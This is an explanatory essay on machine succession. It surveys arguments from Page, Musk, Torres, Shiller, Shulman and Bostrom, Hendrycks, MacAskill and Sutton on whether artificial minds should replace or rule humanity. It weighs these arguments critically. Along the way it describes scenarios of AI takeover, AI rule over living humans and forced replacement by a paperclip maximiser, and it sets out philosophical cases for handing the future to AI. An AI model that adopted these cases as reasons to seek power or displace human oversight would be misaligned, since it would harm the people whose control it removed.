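# Whether machines should succeed humanity, and whom to root for in the transition

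## What machine succession means and who has argued for it

Machine succession means that artificial minds replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life, whether or not any humans survive. A successionist thinks this would be good, or that people should welcome it. The artificial minds that would take over are called successors. The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory of evolution, and for most of that time it interested novelists, philosophers and a few roboticists. People who own and run AI companies now disagree about it, and two of them fell out over it.

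Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google, said at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015 that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported the exchange for The New York Times in *Ego, fear and money*, after speaking to two people who had been at the party.

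Other accounts differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarised it, places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013 and has Page asking why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk gave a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, as Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reported. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he also told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. That story suited his case, but the jury sided with OpenAI. The company's lawyers had argued that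 Musk sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, so the verdict doesn't establish what Page said.

Page's reported remarks cover three different outcomes: merging with machines, losing out to them, and being killed by them. Someone could welcome one of these and dread another.

### Five outcomes

It helps to name each possible fate and ask whether it would end the human species, human control over events, or human culture and values.

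| Outcome | The species | Human control | Culture and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | continues | continues | change as people change them |
| AI rule | continues | ends | continue as far as the AI systems allow |
| Gradual change | ends if everyone changes, or if the unchanged die out | passes to the changed descendants | drift, perhaps a very long way |
| Peaceful replacement | ends | ends | survive only if the heirs keep them up |
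| Forced replacement | ends | ends | survive only if the victors have a use for them |

Humans could remain in control in worlds with very different technology. Governments might ban any AI smarter than people, or people might build such AI and keep it obedient. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, is referring to obedient AI when he speaks of a future in which "AI is just a tool for us".

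AI rule counts as succession even though people stay alive, and may live very well, because they no longer decide where society goes. They might lose that power or give it away, which is called handover. Musk described something like AI rule in an interview with Isaacson that aired on 20 October 2026. According to the summary accompanying Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and mostly leaving them alone.

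Gradual change is the hardest case to classify. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, gives an example in which people edit their genes, connect their brains to computers and stop ageing. Within a generation or two a new species exists, and the last unmodified humans then die out. Its members are the great-grandchildren of people like us. But if the changes go as far as copying minds into software, the beings at the end of the process are artificial, and it becomes hard to say whether humanity has survived or been replaced by successors.

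The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* questions whether someone who gradually became a machine would remain the same person. The machine self would think faster, forget nothing and want different things. The closest comparison is between an adult and the baby he once was, of whom he remembers nothing. If the original person doesn't survive, gradual change may amount to replacement. But few people think that growing up kills the baby, so the comparison can also suggest that the person survives.

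The other doubt is practical. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that humans and AI will not merge by default. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can build a human-machine hybrid, it will no longer be able to beat a pure machine. The chess example is evidence against merging as a way to compete for resources, which is what Page was talking about. It is less relevant to other reasons for merging, such as living longer, and chess has a single measure of success.

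In peaceful replacement, the human population dwindles to nothing and artificial heirs carry on. Alexander tells an optimistic version in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, possibly because they find sex robots more fun than relationships. The heirs remember humanity fondly, make art that no human could follow, and have their own political squabbles.

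His pessimistic story is about forced replacement by a paperclip maximiser, a stock figure of AI safety writing whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine, which is never conscious, kills everyone, converts the galaxy into paperclips and destroys every record of human history for its atoms.

The two stories differ both in how humans go and in who comes after them. Conscious, art-loving machines could take the planet by force, and a gentle decline in births could leave it to machines with no inner life. So even if a replacement is peaceful, we still don't know whether the heirs are worth having.

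### Extinction and what makes it bad

Torres offers the most useful vocabulary here, distinguishing terminal extinction, in which our species ends, from final extinction, in which it ends and leaves no successor. Both kinds of replacement are terminal without being final. This includes replacement by a paperclip maximiser, which Torres calls "a technological case of parricide", because the maximiser outlives us. To describe what is wrong with such a successor, Torres adds the term normative extinction, for cases in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

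People who say they oppose human extinction may mean different things. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) collects some definitions from philosophers who study humanity's long-term future. Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for our species together with any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Under such definitions, *Homo sapiens* could die out without human extinction taking place. Two people could therefore sign the same declaration against extinction while one of them worked to bring about what the other feared. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker says which sense is intended. That is a little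 strong, since most people plainly mean the species, but specialists may not.

Whether a successor can make up for our absence depends partly on whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. On most views, dogs are moral patients and thermostats are not. If no machine can be one, then on views that tie value to someone's interests, a world of machines contains nothing that matters for its own sake, and the case for succession has little to support it.

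But if some machines are moral patients, much depends on how we count welfare. Impersonal value is how good an outcome is when everyone's welfare counts equally, whoever they are. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. To separate the two, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in 1984: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest gap between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because killing everyone also prevents future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that those generations would include 500 trillion people if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so their absence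 does not make extinction worse.

Parfit's comparison does not include machines. If conscious, flourishing artificial minds outlived a war that killed every human, the billions of deaths would be just as terrible, but the future would not be empty. Most of Parfit's reason for treating the deaths of the final one per cent differently would no longer apply. The claim that extinction would be an immense loss usually rests on impersonal value, which on its own gives no reason to want the future's inhabitants to be human.

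The person-affecting view does not imply that humanity should survive either. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Torres discusses, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding to have no children, even if humanity ended as a result. So anyone who thinks a gentle, voluntary replacement by happy machines would still be bad needs a further premise, such as that particular human things, like our arts or our ways of living together, have a value that does not carry over to anyone else's. Another possible premise is species partiality, the target of Page's insult, which means giving human interests extra weight because they are human, or because they are ours.

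### Four questions that get run together

People who argue about succession often answer one question and think they have answered another. They may be asking whether succession would be good, whether it is permissible to bring it about, whether it is inevitable, or whose side we should take.

Someone can think an outcome would be good without thinking it is permissible to cause it. The South African philosopher David Benatar believes it would be better if there were no people, but he distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the kind in which people choose not to have children. Torres reports that nearly all the philosophers who favour extinction also rule out violence. A successionist could likewise say that a world of artificial minds would be better than ours but that nobody has the right to impose it.

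Predicting that machines will succeed humanity is also different from saying that they should. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because someone can expect machines to take over and still resist, if only to delay succession or get better terms. Someone could also think that succession would be wonderful but will never happen.

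Whom to root for is the question people most often skip. Alexander raises it by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, yet he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. If he is right, a successor's good qualities do not by themselves settle whom to root for. Alexander's explanation is that the aliens would violate rights to life, liberty and property, and he says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force. This explains the fleet case well, but it is about what anyone may do to us, and it leaves open whom to back when the newcomers violate no rights and simply do better than we do.

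### From Butler to the "Worthy Successor"

The first well-known forecast of machine succession was "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper letter that the English writer Samuel Butler published in 1863 while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand. He argued that people were creating their own successors and urged them to destroy the machines. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines.

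Some later thinkers welcomed machine succession. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) a "postbiological" world in which humanity has lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". In a line that Torres quotes, Moravec "cheerfully concludes" that humanity will not outlast the next hundred years, and he suggests how to hasten its end. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as a field, wrote in a 1994 article that robots would inherit the Earth as our children. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war over whether to build godlike machines. He called those who want to build them Cosmists and those who want to stop them Terrans, and he thought the war would kill billions.

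Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned a similar outlook into an internet movement in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, speaks of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox lists rich sympathisers, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who put the label in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Their support is evidence that some wealthy people favour fast technological progress, but weaker evidence that they want humanity replaced, because a person can favour fast progress without accepting e/acc's metaphysics.

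In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. Faggella told the audience that humanity carries the flame of consciousness but may not be its best carrier, and that morality should not be tied forever "to 23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly. Faggella told Carson, who had come to defend AI as a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

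Over drinks afterwards, the guests also disagreed with one another. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, though he conceded that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because he said the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human text. In the terms above, the biologist hoped for gradual change and the researcher was content with replacement.

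Samuel's report establishes that some people who build AI systems sincerely hold this view and will say so among people they trust. She judges that it "is not a fringe view", and notes that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy. But attendance at an invitation-only event is weak evidence of how many people hold the view, and the guest list does not show the companies' own positions.

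In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit gave a psychological reason to expect successionist views to spread. It is painful to work on, or even live alongside, a technology that might end humanity. Believing that humanity's end would not be a catastrophe takes away that pain, and the culture already contains ideas that support this belief. This might well explain why the belief spreads, but it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true, since people also find comfort in true beliefs.

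### Torres's objection to the word

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that journalists who write about "successionism" are missing most of the story, because the word covers only people who would build separate machines and let them displace us, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". A larger group in Silicon Valley, made up of transhumanists and members of several related movements, rejects that plan and wants humans to turn themselves into posthumans through drastic enhancement or by uploading their minds to computers. Torres counts many of them as pro-extinctionists too, and expects the public quarrel to be about which kind of extinction is best.

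The point about vocabulary is sound, because gradual change can end in terminal extinction as surely as replacement can, and someone who hears only about successionists will not notice this. Prominent writers treat transformation as something close to a duty. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that preserving humanity for ever as it is now may "squander our legacy".

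Wanting some humans to become posthuman does not by itself show that a person favours extinction, because that person may also want the rest to live on beside them, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres replies that coexistence would not last, because unmodified humans would have no economic or political use, they would consume resources that posthumans could put to other purposes, and nobody would have a reason to keep them. That forecast is not unreasonable, but someone who wants coexistence and misjudges its chances does not therefore want our species gone. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public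 that the species should die out. It seems fairer to say that both men take gradual change seriously than that they hope for what Torres thinks would follow.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Samuel counts Musk among the transhumanists because of his brain-implant company, Neuralink, but adds that Musk may have changed his position. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts up and loads the main one. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that it isn't necessarily deleted afterwards, but its work is over. In April 2025 Musk repeated the thought without saying he hoped it was wrong.

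On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a new version of his old warning. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected harsher readings. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also just suggested that AI models may be moral patients.

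Musk does not say in the post what should happen to the humans. He said more in the interview with Isaacson two weeks later, where, according to Huxiu, he doubted that people could keep final control over minds vastly cleverer than their own. He wanted developers to give AI a love of truth and a curiosity about the universe, so that it would find human civilisation worth preserving. This suggests that AI would rule over living humans rather than replace them. He also repeated his long-standing warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

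## The argument that artificial minds could have better lives

If machines can be moral patients and everyone's welfare counts equally, how well a machine could live matters a great deal. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that artificial minds could live so much better than we do that humanity ought to arrange its own extinction and leave them the planet.

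1. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will live in the future.
2. We will be able to build artificial minds that have whatever makes a human life worth living and lack most of what spoils it, so their lives will be much better than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if they went to artificial minds.
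4. Humanity can die out slowly and in comfort, so the cost to people alive at the time is small.
5. So once we can build such minds, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources.

Step 2 assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. Shiller suggests in a footnote that if a machine behaved as we do because of processes like ours, we would be under pressure to think it had experiences like ours, but he doesn't try to defend the claim fully. Shiller (2022) later warned in *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* that if the public mistakes early digital minds for conscious ones, most of the future's intelligent population may be zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that seem conscious but feel nothing.

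The argument assumes that designers can leave out human failings. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, whether or not this made us happy. As a result, we age, want things we can't have, act against our own interests and treat one another cruelly, but a designer wouldn't need to give artificial minds any of these traits.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, or people raising artificial offspring instead of human ones, and he expects the last humans to have one another and the machines for company. A voluntary process makes the proposal gentler than its conclusion sounds, but also less likely to work, because a few communities that continued to have large families would keep the species going. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, and leaves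 open whether it would be wrong not to.

### Do we owe the future the best lives possible?

Most of the philosophical argument is for step 1, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from the claim, which few people would deny, that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off by making future generations far worse off. His example is heating the planet for profit. The difficulty, which Parfit made famous, is that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people of a hotter world would never have existed in a cooler one, so if their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because we chose a lower level of well-being over a higher one, regardless of who enjoys it. But then it seems equally wrong to pass up a much higher level to avoid a small sacrifice.

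This leaves a gap, because someone can think that we owe our successors a decent world without thinking that we owe them the best one we could provide. That weaker duty explains equally well why wrecking the climate is wrong. Shiller considers a similar reply, that we may leave history on its present course but must not change it for the worse. He answers that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, it may not have a "present course" at all. This is a fair answer to someone who appeals to the status quo, but it doesn't rebut the view that we owe our successors only a decent world, since that duty does not depend on where history was heading.

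He also answers people who think that limitation gives life its depth. He grants that it may, but says it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could always build minds that fail at love or have gambling problems if that turned out to be good for them. Some people would rather improve humans with medicine and genetics. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. He tells those who value diversity that artificial minds could vary far more than people do. He adds that we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities if the species is worth preserving for its own sake.

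Eric Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) argues that machines should replace us because they could be morally better than we are. Dietrich writes that humans are causing a mass extinction, and that evolution has ingrained some of our worst behaviour, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, too deeply for education to remove. He concludes that we should build machines that keep our art, science and decency, and then let them replace us. This argument doesn't depend on machines being happier than people. But it relies on a bleak and disputed reading of human evolution, and a far smaller human population would avoid much of the damage he describes.

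### Multiplying lives by welfare

Shiller doesn't commit himself to a theory of what makes one future better than another. The theory that supports step 3 most directly is the total view, on which

total value = number of lives × average welfare.

Creating a new happy life then counts for as much as adding the same amount of welfare to existing lives. Suppose one unit of resources supports either one human with a welfare of 1 or ten digital minds with a welfare of 5 each, and there are 10,000 units to share out.

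| Who gets the resources | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| All to digital minds | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans | 1 | 499,950 | 499,951 |

The argument is hard to dismiss because an all-digital world is fifty times as valuable as an all-human one. But almost all of the gain comes from creating the digital minds rather than from getting rid of the humans. Keeping one unit of resources in ten thousand for people lowers the total value by 49 points out of 500,000, or about 0.01 per cent.

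The human share also need not be small in absolute terms. A civilisation of digital minds might have far more energy and material than ours. If the resource base grew 10,000-fold, to 100 million units, 0.01 per cent of it would be 10,000 units, as much as humans had in total in the all-human world.

A strict believer in the total view won't be satisfied with this. The loss is still 0.01 per cent, but in the enlarged world that is 490,000 points, nearly as much as the whole all-digital world in the table. Since the view ranks outcomes by their sums, extinction still ranks first. But the believer may have a practical reason to aim for the shared world. Aiming at extinction instead could make a flourishing digital future less likely, perhaps because humans would fight back. If it lowered the chance by more than about one part in ten thousand, the shared world would be the better aim even on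 the total view.

### How Shulman and Bostrom would divide the resources

The 99.99 per cent split comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They call a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency a super-beneficiary, and they describe nine ways a digital mind might become one. It could need less energy than a human. They suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120 times as many months of life. It could also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in one year. And it might feel greater pleasure, because a designer could make its best pleasures as strong as its worst pains. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, since an animal that stays in a fire can lose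 all its future offspring in moments, while no single meal gains it nearly as much.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their list mixes items that make a single mind's claim stronger than a human's with items, such as fast copying, that only make digital minds more numerous. In the example above, the factor of fifty comes from ten times as many minds with lives five times as good. On the total view, this distinction doesn't matter. But someone who doubts that many modest claims add up to one enormous claim will accept the factor of five and question the factor of ten.

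None of this guarantees that digital minds would live well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that competition could drive these minds' wages down to subsistence, and that their owners would have a reason to delete each model as soon as a more productive one could use the same hardware. A market would not select for happiness any more than evolution did. Step 2 of Shiller's argument is about what designers could do, but the conclusion follows only if they do it.

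Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. They estimate that the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option on the total view, and may be at least 90 per cent as good from an ordinary human standpoint. The first figure is right, since the compromise scores 99.990 per cent of the maximum in the table, and it holds however little welfare humans get from their share.

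The second figure is based on the astronomical wealth that digital minds would create, but it also depends on an unstated assumption about how fast extra wealth stops making people better off. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth, counting from today's level, adds the same amount to human welfare. Receiving 0.01 per cent of the wealth instead of all of it then leaves humans four steps short. The Sun puts out more than ten trillion times the energy that humanity now uses, or about thirteen steps, so with 0.01 per cent of that output people would get nine of the thirteen steps, or 69 per cent of the possible gain. Reaching 90 per cent would require resources to grow by forty steps. If instead human wants are nearly satisfied once everyone is a hundred times richer than today, a millionfold growth in resources is enough. So "90+%" is a reasonable guess if people's wants run out, but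 too high if they always want more.

The compromise could be hard to maintain. Suppose a government pays every citizen an equal basic income, and digital minds, who count as citizens, multiply quickly. The payment would shrink until it could no longer feed a human, though it might still cover the cost of running a digital mind. If the government instead valued everyone's benefit equally and tried to do the most good per pound, the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to support. Digital minds would also soon hold most of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom think that limits on copying could be fair, since we would surely limit human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They also suggest making sure that most digital minds want to keep the arrangement, which raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design someone to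 agree with you.

### Who would be better off?

This arithmetic counts the welfare of beings who will exist only if someone creates them. On a person-affecting view, the 500,000 points therefore give us no reason to build digital minds, and if building them would harm living people, we have a reason not to.

Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict version of this view, because it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A moderate version gives some extra weight to people who already exist. In the example, the all-human world would rank above the all-digital one only if that weight were more than fifty. If digital minds also thought thousands of times faster than we do, the weight would have to be far larger.

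Person-affecting views also protect humans only until digital minds exist. After that, the digital minds' interests count too, and an existing mind could use extra hardware to think faster, so giving it our resources would benefit someone who exists. Before then, such views provide no more reason to object to a voluntary, gradual replacement than Narveson had to object to humanity freely choosing to have no children. A person-affecting view therefore removes Shiller's reason for humans to step aside, but it provides little reason for humanity to continue.

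On person-affecting views, what we owe someone can depend on whether that person already exists, and this can depend on who counts as the same person as whom. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a difficulty for these views by considering cases in which one person splits into two. It would be strange if our obligations depended on whether either of the two was really the original, but person-affecting views seem to imply that they do. The difficulty is especially awkward for minds made of software, because they would split whenever someone copied them, which doesn't happen to people.

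Another complaint is that the total view treats people as containers for welfare, so losing one person doesn't matter if another with as much welfare takes their place. It values one life of eighty good years the same as two lives of forty. Combined with a duty to produce the best outcome, the view has harsh implications. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian who shared the world with super-beneficiaries would have to give them everything and let humanity perish, unless we were still useful to them.

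A defender of the total view can reply that it only ranks outcomes and leaves open what anyone may do to bring them about. Death is also a serious loss on this view, because the person misses all the good years they would have had. And Shiller's plan kills nobody. The complaint then rests on the feeling that happiness elsewhere does not make up for the end of humanity, which is not a point about welfare.

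### Numbers without limit

Parfit called the best-known problem with the total view the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, the total view implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) gives a machine version that compares a billion fulfilled humans with a hundred trillion AIs that have just enough small comforts to prefer being switched on. There are 100,000 AIs for each human, so the total view ranks the AI population higher if each AI has more than a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare.

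This is as much a problem for Shiller's successors as for us. Suppose engineers find a way to run 10,000 very simple minds on one unit of resources, each with a welfare of 0.01. That unit now produces 100 points, twice as many as ten flourishing digital minds do. On the total view, someone ought to replace the happy successors with these barely contented minds. Shiller's thesis is about creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, but the formula would justify replacing us with creatures whose lives are worse, if enough of them could live on the same resources.

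Living things raise the same problem. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of recent books on animal and AI minds, puts the number of insects at about ten billion billion. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects would together have more than a thousand times as much as humanity. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who wrote one of the books, has concluded elsewhere that the best future population would probably contain either far more and far smaller beings than ours, such as insects or little programs, or far fewer and far larger ones. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar result by asking whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than the resources needed to build a bigger mind. If it grows more slowly, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones, so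 minds of roughly human size would be the best choice only by coincidence.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong decline to say whether we should accept such conclusions or treat them as proof that a premise is false. Supporters of the total view usually say that our intuitions are unreliable for enormous numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. They can also point out that the steps leading to the repugnant conclusion look like improvements. *Repugnance and replacement*, another forum post, starts with a million people who have excellent lives. The first step makes them slightly happier, at a welfare of 101, and adds 99 million others at a welfare of 1. Nobody is worse off, and more people have lives worth living. The second step puts all 100 million at 3, which raises the total from 200 million to 300 million and the average from 2 to 3, and makes everyone equal.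 Anyone who rejects the final outcome must reject one of the steps.

But the original million have fallen from about 100 to 3. According to the post, because these figures cover whole lives, such a fall can mean that they died early and others replaced them. Someone who cares about those particular people will reject the second step, even though both the total and the average went up.

Counting average welfare instead of the total rules out the swarm, whose average is only 0.01, but it still favors replacing humans. In the table, the all-human world has an average of 1 and the all-digital world an average of 5. The compromise scores 4.99996, because the one remaining human slightly lowers the average. The average view is less favorable to humans than the total view. Suppose a few people could live happily without using any resources that digital minds needed. Their lives would add to total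 welfare but lower the average, so the average view implies that they make the world worse.

### Discounting near-identical minds

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the mistake is judging populations from no particular agent's point of view. On his theory, Eigenism, an agent has reason to care about each being in proportion to how much of the agent's own pattern that being carries, such as its memories, values, relationships and projects. The value of an outcome to an agent is the sum of every being's well-being, each multiplied by that being's connectedness to the agent, which runs from 0 to 1. An agent with a connectedness of 1 to itself and 0 to everyone else is an egoist, while an agent with a connectedness of 1 to everyone is a utilitarian.

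The proposal most relevant to replacement is to discount redundant copies. In the simplest version, beings that carry the same piece of a pattern divide the credit for it equally, so a thousand identical copies of a mind together have no more weight than one. Hendrycks compares them to the last thousand surviving copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 of them loses nothing of the play, but shredding the last one destroys it. Two copies of a mind begin to count separately only as different experiences make them diverge.

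He applies this to whole communities. Suppose a flourishing society considers adding a vast number of barely happy strangers, who share only generic things with it, such as its language and common knowledge. Call the generic part of the society's pattern *g*, a fraction between 0 and 1. However many strangers arrive, they share the credit for *g* among themselves and with the people already there, so their total contribution can never exceed *g* × their average welfare. Adding them makes things worse, because they take credit away from people who are better off. The repugnant conclusion doesn't follow, since after a certain point extra people add almost nothing.

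This argument works against the swarm but less well against Shiller. It depends on the newcomers being worse off than the people they join, and Shiller's successors are better off. If they take over credit from less happy humans, value rises under the same equation. Outright replacement is harder to justify, because it destroys the part of the pattern that only humans carry. Before replacement, the humans in the example hold the whole pattern at a welfare of 1, for a value of 1. Afterwards, digital minds hold a fraction *g* of it at a welfare of 5, for a value of 5*g*. Replacement therefore increases value if *g* is more than a fifth. If the successors were a thousand times as happy as we are, the threshold would be a thousandth.

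Hendrycks would say that alien or mass-produced AIs carry almost nothing of ours. He imagines the mayor of Chicago considering selling the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times stronger than any human pleasure. Hendrycks thinks the sale would betray the community because the machine has no part in its life. That may be right about a machine that only feels bliss, but it's less clear for minds that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Eigenism takes the number of successors out of the calculation, which is an improvement, but it still counts how happy they are and how much they resemble us, and neither necessarily favours keeping humans.

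The discount also applies to suffering. If a thousand identical minds are in agony, it divides the weight of their shared pattern among them, so their pain counts for no more in total than one mind's would. An agent who cared about them only in this way would think it no worse to run many copies of a tortured mind than to run one. It seems hard to believe that each copy's pain matters less because another copy is in pain too.

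One can value variety without favouring any particular community. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill compares a world of very different people, all with excellent lives, with a world that contains the same number of exact copies of the happiest of them. Most standard theories rank the world of copies higher. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest member would improve it. The improved world would have exactly the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so a theory that ranks worlds only by welfare levels must rank these two equally. It must therefore rank the world of copies above the original varied world.

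MacAskill thinks the best future would not consist of one maximally efficient mind run over and over again. On his view, each kind of experience has a place in a landscape of possible experiences, and each new example adds value at its own place and at those nearby. The first few examples add a lot, and later ones add less and less. In a toy version with nine places, endless copies of one kind of life can never be worth more than 6, while a varied population can approach 9. Like Eigenism, the view has difficulty with suffering, because it implies that more of one kind of misery adds very little badness when there is already a vast amount of it. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

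If humans have kinds of experience that no other beings have, losing them would make the future worse, and a small human population would be worth far more than the single point the table gives it. But the view, as MacAskill describes it, values the kind of experience and gives no extra credit for having it in a human body. If a digital mind could have an experience just like a human one, that experience would count the same.

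## The argument that evolution leads to machines and cannot be stopped

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued for welcoming succession in "AI Succession", a talk at the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. His case doesn't depend on whether machines would live better than we do, because he expects them to take over either way. "I don't think we should fear succession," he told the audience. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes this line and condemns him as an AI "collaborationist". In *Import AI 340* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that the talk described no killer machines, and that Sutton expected humanity to get a "comfortable retirement" if we managed the transition carefully.

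Sutton set out the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

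He concluded that succession is inevitable, though he allowed that the successors might be humans who had augmented themselves with AI. That would be a gradual change, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect our altered descendants to be in charge. Patel did accept every step, and disagreed with him only about how to feel about succession.

### Where the forecast becomes advice

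The four steps are a prediction, and Sutton told Patel that the predicted future could turn out well or badly. He then began giving advice, saying, "I do encourage people to think positively about it."

One of his reasons was that working out intelligence would be a triumph for science, since people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds. He also thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him open to change, and he warned against the "feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first.

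Understanding intelligence would be a triumph to be proud of, but we could achieve it without giving up power. Patel answered the point about change by noting that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, so someone in Russia in the 1900s could see that the tsar was making a mess of things and still want to know what kind of change was on offer. If the order of arrival doesn't entitle humans to the future, it doesn't entitle machines to it either.

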